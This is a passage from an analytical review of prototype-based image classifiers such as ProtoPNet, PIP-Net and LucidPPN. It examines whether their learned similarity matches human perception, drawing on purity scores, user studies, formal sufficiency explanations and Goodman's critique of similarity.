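Suppose there are three prototypes. If one version of a patch scores (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the other (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the dot product is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the second version scores (0.1, 0.9, 0) instead, the dot product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Even if both versions score (0.5, 0.5, 0), the loss is 0.69, so training also favors assigning each patch clearly to one prototype.

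The network could bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch to the same prototype. A second loss prevents that by penalizing any prototype that appears in no photograph in a training batch. After 10 epochs, training adds a classification loss to these two and continues for 60 more.

Nauta and colleagues choose alterations that leave the two versions similar in a person's eyes, and they argue that this brings human perception into the training. This addresses the second half of the two-way condition, that patches which look alike to a person should get similar scores. It does less for the first half, because the alignment loss only compares two versions of the same patch and so does not penalize a prototype that responds to both a sun and a dog. PIP-Net drops the cluster term that would pull the two together, but nothing directly pushes them apart.

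The network also learns to ignore only the changes the program makes. If a training image already contains compression artifacts, both versions start with them, so the alignment loss does little to teach the network to ignore them. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) criticizes prototype networks more broadly, arguing that because their prototypes are trained without concept labels, they may capture recurring visual patterns that do not match any concept people use.

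### What part purity measures

Nauta and colleagues tested how consistently each of their prototypes matches the same part of the bird. For each prototype, they took the ten highest-scoring CUB patches, each 32 × 32 pixels, and checked which labeled body parts had their centers inside each patch. Purity is the share of the ten patches that contain the most common part. If eight contain the center of the beak and no other part appears more often, purity is 0.8. The table gives each network's average purity across its prototypes, measured on test photographs.

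| Network | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, before training with class labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, before training with class labels | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, fully trained | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

PIP-Net's purity of 0.93 is impressive, but much of it comes from the backbone. With a ResNet, PIP-Net improves on ProtoPNet by 0.19, and switching to ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, adds another 0.28. The table has no ProtoPNet with a ConvNeXt backbone, so it does not show how much of the higher figure comes from PIP-Net's training. With a ResNet, the label-free stage alone produced less pure prototypes than ProtoPNet did. Training two views to share a prototype seems to help only when combined with class labels, a good backbone, or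 both.

Purity can also be higher or lower than perceived similarity would suggest. A red head and a blue head count as the same part, although many people would say they look different. A prototype that responds to anything bright blue would have low purity, although a person would understand it immediately. Nauta and colleagues mention this second case as a possible reason why some of their prototypes score low.

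They nevertheless conclude that the match with body parts indicates that PIP-Net "closes the 'semantic gap'", though they did not ask people to judge any of the matches. Their figures support a narrower claim, that PIP-Net's prototypes usually stay on one part of the bird. This is an improvement, since a user can at least learn that a prototype is about heads, but not whether the network recognizes a head by its color, outline or feathers.

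### Showing several patches for each prototype

*This Looks Like Those* addresses that question by showing the user more pictures. Its method, ProtoConcepts, replaces each prototype's single vector with a ball of radius r in latent space. Every patch inside the ball gets the same score. In the version based on ProtoPNet, a patch gets ProtoPNet's usual score for its squared distance d from the center, capped at the score for d = r. If r is 0.31, a patch with a d of 0.0186 would score 4.0 in ProtoPNet but scores 1.4 here, the same as a patch with a d of 0.31.

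All training patches inside the ball count equally, so any of them can represent the prototype, and the user sees several. The method skips projection and, at the end of training, switches off any ball that contains no training patch.

Several patches narrow down what a prototype might mean. If they show a head, a wing and a tail in the same shade of blue, the match is likely based on color, but if they show heads in five different colors, it is probably based on shape or texture.

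Often, though, the patches will have more than one thing in common. In the ProtoPNet version, each prototype belongs to one species, and training pulls patches from photographs of that species toward it. The user may well see ten blue heads with the same beak and feathers, and ten more photographs of the same species would not help show which of these features the prototype represents. If that species' training files were all heavily compressed, the ten patches would share compression artifacts too.

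The ten patches on display are also all matches, so however varied they are, they cannot show a user that blue is necessary. For that, the user would need to see a low-scoring head that differs from the others only in color.

The training may even work against the method's aim. ProtoPNet's cluster term brings each photograph close to one prototype of its species. ProtoConcepts brings it close to several, and in its ProtoPNet version to all ten of the species' prototypes. This strengthens the assumption that Nauta and colleagues blame for the semantic gap. A large enough ball could contain both the sun and the dog, although a penalty on the radius keeps the balls from growing too large. The user would then at least see both among the pictures.

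### Separating color from shape and texture

Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) argue in *LucidPPN* that more patches do not solve the problem, because each patch still combines color, shape and texture. Their network separates color from shape and texture before it computes any score. It is the most direct attempt so far to show users what a match depends on.

LucidPPN has two branches. One receives a grayscale copy of the photograph, so it can use shape and texture but not hue. The other receives a color copy shrunk to one pixel per grid position, so each pixel represents a square of roughly 8 × 8 pixels in the original. This branch processes each pixel separately, so it can use color but not outlines or patterns.

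At every position, each branch gives each prototype a score between 0 and 1, which Pach and colleagues call its resemblance. The network multiplies the two branches' scores, keeps each prototype's highest product, and averages these products over the prototypes of a species.

In their example, a photograph of a lazuli bunting, the two branches score one prototype 0.9 and 0.8, so its combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other three prototypes have combined scores of 0.90, 1.00 and 0.81. The species score is the average of the four, 0.86.

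Because the network multiplies the scores, a patch has to score high in both branches to count as a good match. If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.1 for color, the product is 0.09, and the user can see that the low score comes from color. With ProtoPNet, the user would see only one low score.

LucidPPN also gives its prototypes a fixed order, so the first prototype of every species might be a head and the second a wing. It takes the part locations from PDiscoNet, a separate network that learns to divide objects into parts without part labels. When Pach and colleagues left out this supervision, the prototypes of a species all focused on its single most distinctive part.

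"Resemblance" is a slightly misleading name for these scores, because training pushes the grayscale score and the product toward 1 for prototypes of the right species and toward 0 for all others. If two species of sparrow have heads that look the same in gray, training rewards the network for scoring one low against the other's head prototype. The second half of the two-way condition can therefore fail in LucidPPN as it does in ProtoPNet.

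#### What happens when the colors change

Pach and colleagues tested how much their network depends on color by randomly shifting the hues of the CUB test photographs, then rescaling each pixel to keep its brightness the same. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Network | Original photographs | Photographs with shifted hues |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9 | 71.7 |
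| LucidPPN's grayscale branch alone | 80.3 | 80.3 |

The result in the last row is expected because the grayscale branch receives only a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. The edit preserves this sum, which is the pixel's brightness, so the branch's input was practically the same in both tests. The result confirms that the edit worked as intended, but it is not evidence that the branch has learned to cope with unusual colors.

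PIP-Net's drop of 31 points is more informative. Its prototypes stay on one body part with a purity of 0.93, but much of its accuracy depends on hue, which its explanations do not mention. The training method may be partly responsible. Pach and colleagues say they altered the training photographs with the same method as PIP-Net, TAWideNoColor, whose name suggests that it leaves colors unchanged. If so, the alignment loss would never have taught PIP-Net to treat two differently colored versions of a bird as the same.

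LucidPPN lost 10 points, about a third as many. In another comparison on ordinary CUB photographs, its color branch raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 80.4 to 81.8 percent. With shifted hues, adding the color branch left accuracy 8.6 points below that of the grayscale branch alone.

Losing less accuracy when birds are recolored does not necessarily make a network more like a person, since a birder might not call an indigo cardinal a cardinal either. The test measures how much each network relies on hue. LucidPPN's advantage for users is that its two scores are supposed to show this reliance for each match. Pach and colleagues also tested whether people can read this reliance from the scores.

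#### Guessing the network's decision

In the first study, 90 people recruited online each answered ten questions about bird photographs. For each photograph, they saw the prototypes of the two species that the network considered most likely, without any scores, and guessed which species the network had chosen. Thirty people saw explanations from LucidPPN, thirty from PIP-Net, and thirty from a single-branch network. The single-branch network has the same architecture and part supervision as LucidPPN's grayscale branch but receives color photographs.

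Against a chance level of 50 percent, people guessed correctly 67.9 percent of the time with LucidPPN, 60.0 percent with PIP-Net and 69.9 percent with the single-branch network. The single-branch network does not separate color, yet people did about as well with it as with LucidPPN. Pach and colleagues conclude that the part supervision accounts for most of the benefit. Comparing a head with a head and a wing with a wing seems to help people.

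The advantage over PIP-Net is also less certain than it looks. The p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect an advantage for LucidPPN. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. LucidPPN also always showed four prototypes per species, while PIP-Net showed between one and four, so people may have guessed better with LucidPPN partly because they had more to look at.

#### Recognizing when color mattered

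In the second study, forty people rated, from 1 to 5, how much color had influenced LucidPPN's prediction. All of them saw the separated display, with gray patches, a color bar and colored patches, but only some also saw the numeric scores of the two branches.

People without the scores were right 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while those with the scores were right 60.9 percent of the time. The separated pictures, the visible part of the redesign, did not help people on their own, but adding the scores helped modestly.

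The study's design may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Pach and colleagues counted color as important if LucidPPN classified the photograph correctly and its grayscale branch alone did not. This criterion applies to the whole photograph, but each question showed only one randomly chosen prototype. If color had mattered for the wing and the question showed the head, participants did not have the information they needed to answer. A better test would ask about the match shown.

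#### What remains merged

LucidPPN does not separate shape, texture and contrast from one another, which Pach and colleagues list as its main limitation. But it does score color separately. In a ProtoPNet, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues found a misleading webbed-foot prototype that depended on red. LucidPPN would presumably give a webbed foot of another color a high score for shape and texture and a low score for color, so the user could see why it failed to match.

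For the red-eye prototype that responded to stripes, LucidPPN could show that the red was unimportant. But its grayscale branch handles both the round outline of the eye and the stripes around it, so the user would still have to guess which of the two mattered. Compression artifacts would also reach that branch, because JPEG changes a picture's brightness as well as its color.

What each branch contributes also depends partly on how the network is trained. One loss term trains the grayscale branch to classify as well as it can without color, and Pach and colleagues found that removing this term lowered accuracy. Where color and shape identify a species equally well, the network has learned to use shape, so a low weight for color in an explanation does not mean that color would have been useless.

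### Splitting prototypes that mix two concepts

*Personalized Interpretability* describes YoursProtoP, a method that lets a user split a PIP-Net prototype that mixes two concepts, such as heads and wings. The program copies the prototype, the user sorts its patches into two groups, and a short round of training specializes the original in one group and the copy in the other. This training changes only the two prototypes and the weights that connect them to the classes.

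A user cannot look through hundreds of prototypes, so the program compares the feature vectors of each prototype's patches and flags for review any prototype whose patches form at least two separate clusters. This works only when the backbone separates the two concepts. If the backbone gives a sun and a dog nearly the same vector, the program finds one cluster and does not flag the prototype.

In the 54-person study mentioned earlier, each participant judged the ten prototypes that the program had ranked as most mixed for one dataset.

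| Dataset | Prototypes that people called inconsistent | Split prototypes that people rated more consistent | Agreement between people on how to sort the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

On birds, people also agreed with the program's own sorting 92 percent of the time. In these cases the backbone separated the two concepts as the participants did, and only the prototype had merged them. This is encouraging for efforts to fix prototypes without retraining the backbone. The low agreement on cats and dogs may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which the method cannot handle in one step.

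The ratings after the split are weaker evidence than the ratings before it, because participants had just sorted the patches themselves and may have been inclined to approve of their own work. A control group that saw an arbitrary split would have shown how much this affected the ratings. Participants also judged only whether a prototype's patches belong together, whereas a user reading an explanation has to judge whether they resemble the matching patch of a new photograph.

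### Features from models trained without labels

Several recent designs take their features from DINO or DINOv2, vision transformers that learn from unlabeled images. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, group the image patches of each species into three or five clusters of about equal size and use each cluster's average as a prototype. They then add a few layers to the backbone and train those layers on bird images while the prototypes stay fixed.

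Zhu and colleagues report that a better backbone does not automatically make existing networks clearer. When they trained the original ProtoPNet on DINOv2 features, it reached about 88 percent accuracy on CUB, but its consistency score, which measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs, was about 1 percent. In the examples they show, its most active regions lay mostly in the background. Pach and colleagues list a consistency of 28.3 percent for a ProtoPNet. Zhu and colleagues' own network reached a consistency of 66.4 percent with five prototypes per species.

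Zhu and colleagues also measure distinctiveness, which is high when the prototypes of a species highlight different regions. Their network scored 94.5 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for TesNet. Higher distinctiveness makes the explanations less repetitive, but prototypes can cover the head, wing and tail without any of their matches looking right to a person. Like Kim and Ha, Zhu and colleagues rely on automatic measures in their main experiments.

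*DisParQ* describes each image with two kinds of code. One represents the concept a region shows, such as a wheel, and the other represents how that wheel differs from the typical wheel. It computes the second code by subtracting the concept's prototype from the region's average features and replacing the difference with the nearest entry in a list. Each image uses at most 16 of 1,024 concepts, and every location belongs to exactly one of them.

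This solves a problem that PIP-Net leaves open, because a red head and a blue head can share a concept and still have different codes. But the code for the difference has no name, and it may record color, texture, shape or something people cannot see. A user has to infer its meaning from example images, much as with the original prototypes. *DisParQ* reports that its concepts are more consistent across images than those of a competing language-based method, and that a user study confirmed this.

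Other researchers try to change which cues the network uses. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) combines prototypes with a component that penalizes reliance on texture, and tests the network on cue-conflict images like those Geirhos and colleagues used. An ordinary ResNet-50 answered with the texture's category 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 29.7 percent for the new network. When a familiar texture covered an unfamiliar shape, the texture misled the ResNet-50 in 70.3 percent of cases and the new network in 40.5 percent.

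The network with prototypes but no penalty failed on about 73 percent of those images, so adding prototypes alone did not make the network less dependent on texture. Even the full network recognized only 29.8 percent of the shapes. Relying more on shape should bring a network closer to how people name objects, but these tests do not measure whether people would accept its matches.

### How much accuracy the redesigns cost

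How much accuracy a clearer design loses depends on what it is compared with. The table gives each design's accuracy on CUB, in percent, next to the closest available comparison.

| Design | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 84.3 | 79.2 for ProtoPNet with an older backbone |
| LucidPPN | 81.5 | 86.6 for the single-branch network with color photographs |
| PIP-Net after splitting ten prototypes | 84.3 | 84.3 before the split |
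| Zhu and colleagues, five prototypes per species | 90.8 | 90.4 for TesNet with the same backbone |

PIP-Net beats an older prototype network, but that comparison doesn't show whether it loses accuracy relative to an ordinary network. On PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with labeled parts, Nauta and colleagues found that PIP-Net reached 85 percent accuracy and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91 percent, although they had not tuned PIP-Net much for this dataset.

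LucidPPN has the cleanest comparison, because the single-branch network differs from it mainly in not separating color. Separating color lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on birds, where users would most want to know whether color mattered. The drop was 3.3 points on dog breeds, but only 0.6 on flowers and 0.3 on cars. Car models come in many colors, so color does little to help a network tell them apart.

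*This Looks Like Those* reports accuracy similar to that of the networks it modifies. *DisParQ* stays within 0.2 points of its DINOv2 backbone on ImageNet and within 2.2 points on four more specialized datasets, including CUB.

Splitting prototypes did not reduce accuracy on CUB, but the test covered only ten of roughly 500. On a synthetic dataset of cartoon-like birds, where the researchers split many more, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Repairing every mixed prototype in a network would probably reduce accuracy somewhat and require a lot of sorting, since participants took six to ten minutes to sort ten prototypes.

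## Does the gap defeat the claim that prototype reasoning is transparent?

The redesigns narrow the gap between the network's similarity and people's but don't close it, so it matters how much of the original claim depends on closing it. Chen and colleagues called ProtoPNet interpretable "in the sense that it has a transparent reasoning process when making predictions". "Transparent" could mean that users can check how the scores add up to the decision, that they can predict the decision, or that they know why each score is high. A prototype network can be transparent in one of these senses without being transparent in the others.

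### Checking the sum

Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. Anyone who has the 2,000 scores and the weights can redo the addition and get the network's answer. Whether the prototypes are meaningful has to be tested, and the human studies and the experiments with artifacts give reason to doubt that they are.

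In practice, users see only some of the scores, usually the highest. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead, using an invented five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
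| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal gets 115 points in both images, while the emperor gets 47 in image A and 137 in image B. If the display shows only the highest-scoring prototype, both images get the same explanation, a royal's beak with a score of 8, even though the network labels them differently.

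### Listing enough scores to guarantee the decision

Soria and colleagues propose a remedy, the abductive latent explanation (ALE). It is a set of statements about similarities that is sufficient for the decision, meaning that any image for which the statements are true must get the same label.

The simplest kind of ALE lists prototypes in order, starting with the highest score. Every prototype not on the list must score between 0 and the lowest score listed. The program assumes that each unlisted prototype scores at whichever end of that range most helps a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the list is long enough. Otherwise, the program adds the next prototype and tries again.

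If the explanation for image A lists only the royal's beak, every other prototype could score as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor gets 216 points and the royal 120, so the list does not guarantee the decision. Adding the emperor's neck patch, which scored 3, limits the remaining prototypes to 3. The emperor can then get at most 81 points against the royal's 95, so these two scores are enough to guarantee the decision. The neck patch is evidence for the losing species, and a user needs to see its score to know that this evidence was weak.

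A second kind of ALE uses distances in latent space. The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so a patch's distance from one prototype limits its possible distances from the others. Suppose a patch is at a distance of 0.2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at a distance of 1 from another. The patch must then be between 0.8 and 1.2 from the second prototype, and ProtoPNet's formula gives that match a score between 0.53 and 0.94. The program collects patch-prototype pairs until they guarantee the decision, then removes every pair that isn't needed for the guarantee.

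#### How long the lists are

For a ProtoPNet trained on CUB, the ordered list contained 239 prototypes on average. The average was 25 for car models and 9 for handwritten digits, the only one of seven datasets with an average below ten. ProtoPNet's standard explanation uses ten prototypes, so Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all such explanations from their networks are misleading.

This overstates the result, because an average above ten does not show that most lists are longer than ten. The average of 12.3 for correctly classified cars could come from a minority of very long lists. The worst case may also never occur in a photograph, because the program lets every unlisted score vary independently, while a real bird with an emperor's beak would usually have the neck patch too. But the penguin example shows that a short list can omit what decided the outcome.

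In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other prototype networks. The table gives the results for ordered lists on CUB.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Average number of prototypes listed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 | 38 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 | 156 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 | 44 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 | 218 |

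Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its last layer, in which most weights are zero and none are negative. The standard deviations indicate a lot of variation around the averages. PIP-Net probably uses only a handful of prototypes for many photographs and a hundred or more for a few.

Lists also tend to be longer when the network is wrong. In the 2025 experiments, the average list grew from 217 prototypes for correct predictions to 352 for wrong ones on CUB, and from 12 to 141 on cars. This makes sense if wrong predictions tend to win by a smaller margin, since a narrow lead takes more scores to secure. With the distance method, the explanation of a wrong prediction on CUB had to include all 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes. An explanation that long is useless to read, but its length could warn a user not to trust the prediction.

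#### A guarantee about scores that nobody understands

An ALE guarantees that the label follows if the similarity scores are as listed, but it doesn't explain what produced those scores. If a network had learned compression artifacts, the list would show high scores for heads and wings, and the guarantee would be valid without any mention of compression. The ordered list also omits where in the image each match occurred, so the guarantee could still be valid if faint noise had moved a head prototype's match to a stomach.

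Soria and colleagues argue that ALEs are more interpretable than explanations made of pixels because they refer to concepts people can handle. They also acknowledge that prototypes are not directly linked to human concepts. This limitation undermines their argument, at least for prototypes like the misleading ones Nauta and colleagues found.

The guarantee is still useful because it identifies the similarities that users would have to understand to follow the decision. For PIP-Net on birds, that is 18 matches on average. The distance method could also start from the matches that a person finds convincing and check whether they are enough to guarantee the label.

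### Predicting the decision

Whether people can predict a prototype network's decision depends on what the explanation includes. When shown class numbers and relative confidences, people predicted ProtoPNet's decision correctly 96.01 percent of the time, although people had accepted only 40.41 percent of its matches as similar. The gap therefore does not prevent people from predicting the decision when they have this information.

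But the similarity scores exist only after the network has processed the image. Someone who wants to know in advance how it will classify a certain kind of photograph can't do the backbone's arithmetic in their head, so they have to estimate the scores from their own sense of which patches look alike. Where that sense differs from the network's, the prediction can be wrong. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier on images from a new scanner needs this kind of prediction, and scores for old images don't provide it.

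### Knowing why a score is high

The last layer is the only part of a ProtoPNet simple enough for a person to follow. The similarity scores it combines depend on features computed by the backbone, which is as opaque as in any other deep network.

The pictures reveal little about what a match is based on. In Nauta and colleagues' white pelican example, four prototypes look very similar to the human eye. For one test photograph, the match to the first prototype depended mostly on shape and contrast, the match to the third on texture, and the other two on hue. A user seeing these pairs would probably think the network had found the same resemblance four times.

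One prototype can also match different photographs for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues describe a prototype for which shape was the most important property overall, yet some test photographs scored high against it because of hue, texture or contrast. So even an accurate label for a prototype does not explain every match it makes.

The problem is worse when a patch covers more than one object. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce prototypes from a ProtoPNet applied to housing prices, with examples from cheaper and more expensive neighborhoods. The patches are large and contain many elements, so a user cannot tell which elements the network associates with the price.

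### Similar in what respect?

Philosophers and psychologists debated what it means to call two things similar long before prototype networks existed. The best-known attack on the notion of similarity is an essay by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, first published in English in 1970, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch. The argument below follows the French translation, *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020).

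Suppose two things are more similar the more properties they share. Goodman treats having a property as belonging to a class of things. If the universe contained only three photographs, any two would have exactly two classes in common, the class of those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so every pair would be equally similar.

If we count only the important properties, similarity depends on who is comparing. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape, size and color of the bags, while the pilot cares mostly about their weight and the owners about where they are going. Similarity, like motion, therefore has no meaning without a frame of reference. Goodman adds that, unlike motion, similarity becomes redundant once that frame is specified. Saying that two birds are similar in having dotted plumage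 means only that both have dotted plumage.

"This looks like that" is incomplete because it doesn't tell the user what counts as similar. ProtoPNet's backbone and distance formula determine this exactly, so the objection applies to the explanation and not to the classifier. The objection also suggests that once someone correctly adds "because both are dotted", those words provide most of the explanation and the picture of the prototype becomes an illustration.

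Goodman also describes three disks, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color is common to all three. The patches that score high against a prototype may be related in the same way, if one resembles it in shape and another in hue. The prototype would then represent no single feature.

#### Why similarity works between people

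In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) responded to Goodman's challenge as psychologists. They quote his description of similarity as "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an imposter, a quack" and agree that the respect in which two things are similar is crucial. But they argue that people do not need that respect specified each time, because the process of comparing two things systematically determines it.

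Their evidence is that judgments of similarity change in predictable ways. People rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context was pets than when they had no context. Asked what "a cloud is like a sponge" means, five-year-olds typically answer that both are round and fluffy, while adults say that both hold water and give it back later. Because these shifts follow from age, knowledge and context, similarity is flexible but not arbitrary. *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) describes judging similarity as alignment, in which people match the structure of two mental representations, as they do when they understand an analogy.

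This is a good reply to Goodman, but it does not carry over to prototype networks. People can usually work out what someone means by a resemblance because they compare things in roughly the same way. ProtoPNet also fixes the respect in which patches count as similar, but its users do not share its way of comparing them. Medin and colleagues anticipate a related criticism, that ratings look stable because researchers and participants share natural constraints, a "hidden contract". Whether or not that criticism of psychology is fair, people do not share such constraints with a network's backbone.

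### Is the two-way condition the right test?

Hoffmann and colleagues compare the network with "a human", as though all people judged similarity alike. Medin and colleagues describe the agreement between raters as fairly good, though perhaps lower than one might expect. They also cite a study in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles. A network that matched two warblers by a mark only birders notice could fail the condition with beginners and pass it with birders.

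One half of the condition requires similar scores for patches that look alike. Taken literally, this would make expertise a fault, because many species look alike to a beginner and a useful classifier has to tell them apart.

Beginners can also learn to see as experts do. If users could learn with some practice to match patches as the network does, an initial mismatch would not matter much. But they would need someone to point out what to look for. A field guide can mark a wing bar with an arrow and name it, whereas ProtoPNet draws a rectangle around the wing bar and everything near it. Practice would probably not help at all with noise too faint to see. A more reasonable condition would be that people can learn the network's similarity, even if they don't share it at first.

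The condition also allows no exceptions, so a single counterexample refutes it. Two radiologists would fail it as well. Hoffmann and colleagues do not apply it that strictly. They argue that it must hold for ProtoPNet to be interpretable and show that neither direction always holds, yet they write that ProtoPNets usually lead to decisions people can understand. They do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they describe their paper as a call for caution. These statements are consistent only if interpretability is a matter of degree that depends on how often the condition fails and on which images.

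The condition is also too weak, since it covers verdicts but not reasons. In the compression experiment, for example, people and the network agreed, though "mostly for different reasons", as Hoffmann and colleagues put it. Users need to agree with the network about what makes two patches similar, because otherwise they cannot predict which changes to a photograph would raise or lower the score.

### Repair the similarity or explain it?

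Cynthia Rudin, a coauthor of the ProtoPNet paper, is a leading advocate of models that are interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues summarize her argument that methods that approximate a black box after it has been trained cannot guarantee that they show its actual reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that attention models highlight the parts of an image a network focuses on but do not point to similar cases.

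The gap does not refute the argument that prototype reasoning is transparent, because a similarity score is a step in the network's calculation whether or not a person sees the resemblance. Researchers could therefore find the prototypes that responded to color charts in skin photographs and switch them off, which restored most of the lost accuracy.

But the argument is more limited than it seems, because the methods that investigate why a score is high, such as editing the photograph or tracing relevance back to pixels, are themselves post hoc. A prototype network still needs such methods, though to explain its scores rather than its decision. This is progress, because why one patch matched one prototype is a narrower question than why the network chose a species. Still, anyone who distrusts post hoc explanations of a black box should have similar doubts about post hoc explanations of a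 score.

Nauta and colleagues question whether people and networks will judge similarity in exactly the same way. They therefore leave the network's similarity measure as it is and add an explanation of what it responds to. On this view, the gap is a reason not to show pictures alone. A network could fail the two-way condition and still inform its users if they knew, for example, that a match depended on texture. This approach leaves accuracy unchanged, but the explanation is only as good as the importance scores.

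Elhadri and colleagues instead recommend aligning prototypes and the network's reasoning with human expectations without reducing performance. They write that the challenge of bridging the two kinds of similarity "remains unresolved". Based on work up to 2025, they conclude that neither showing several patches per prototype nor separating color, as LucidPPN does, fully solves the problem. LucidPPN also loses accuracy on birds, so bringing a network closer to human perception can reduce its accuracy.
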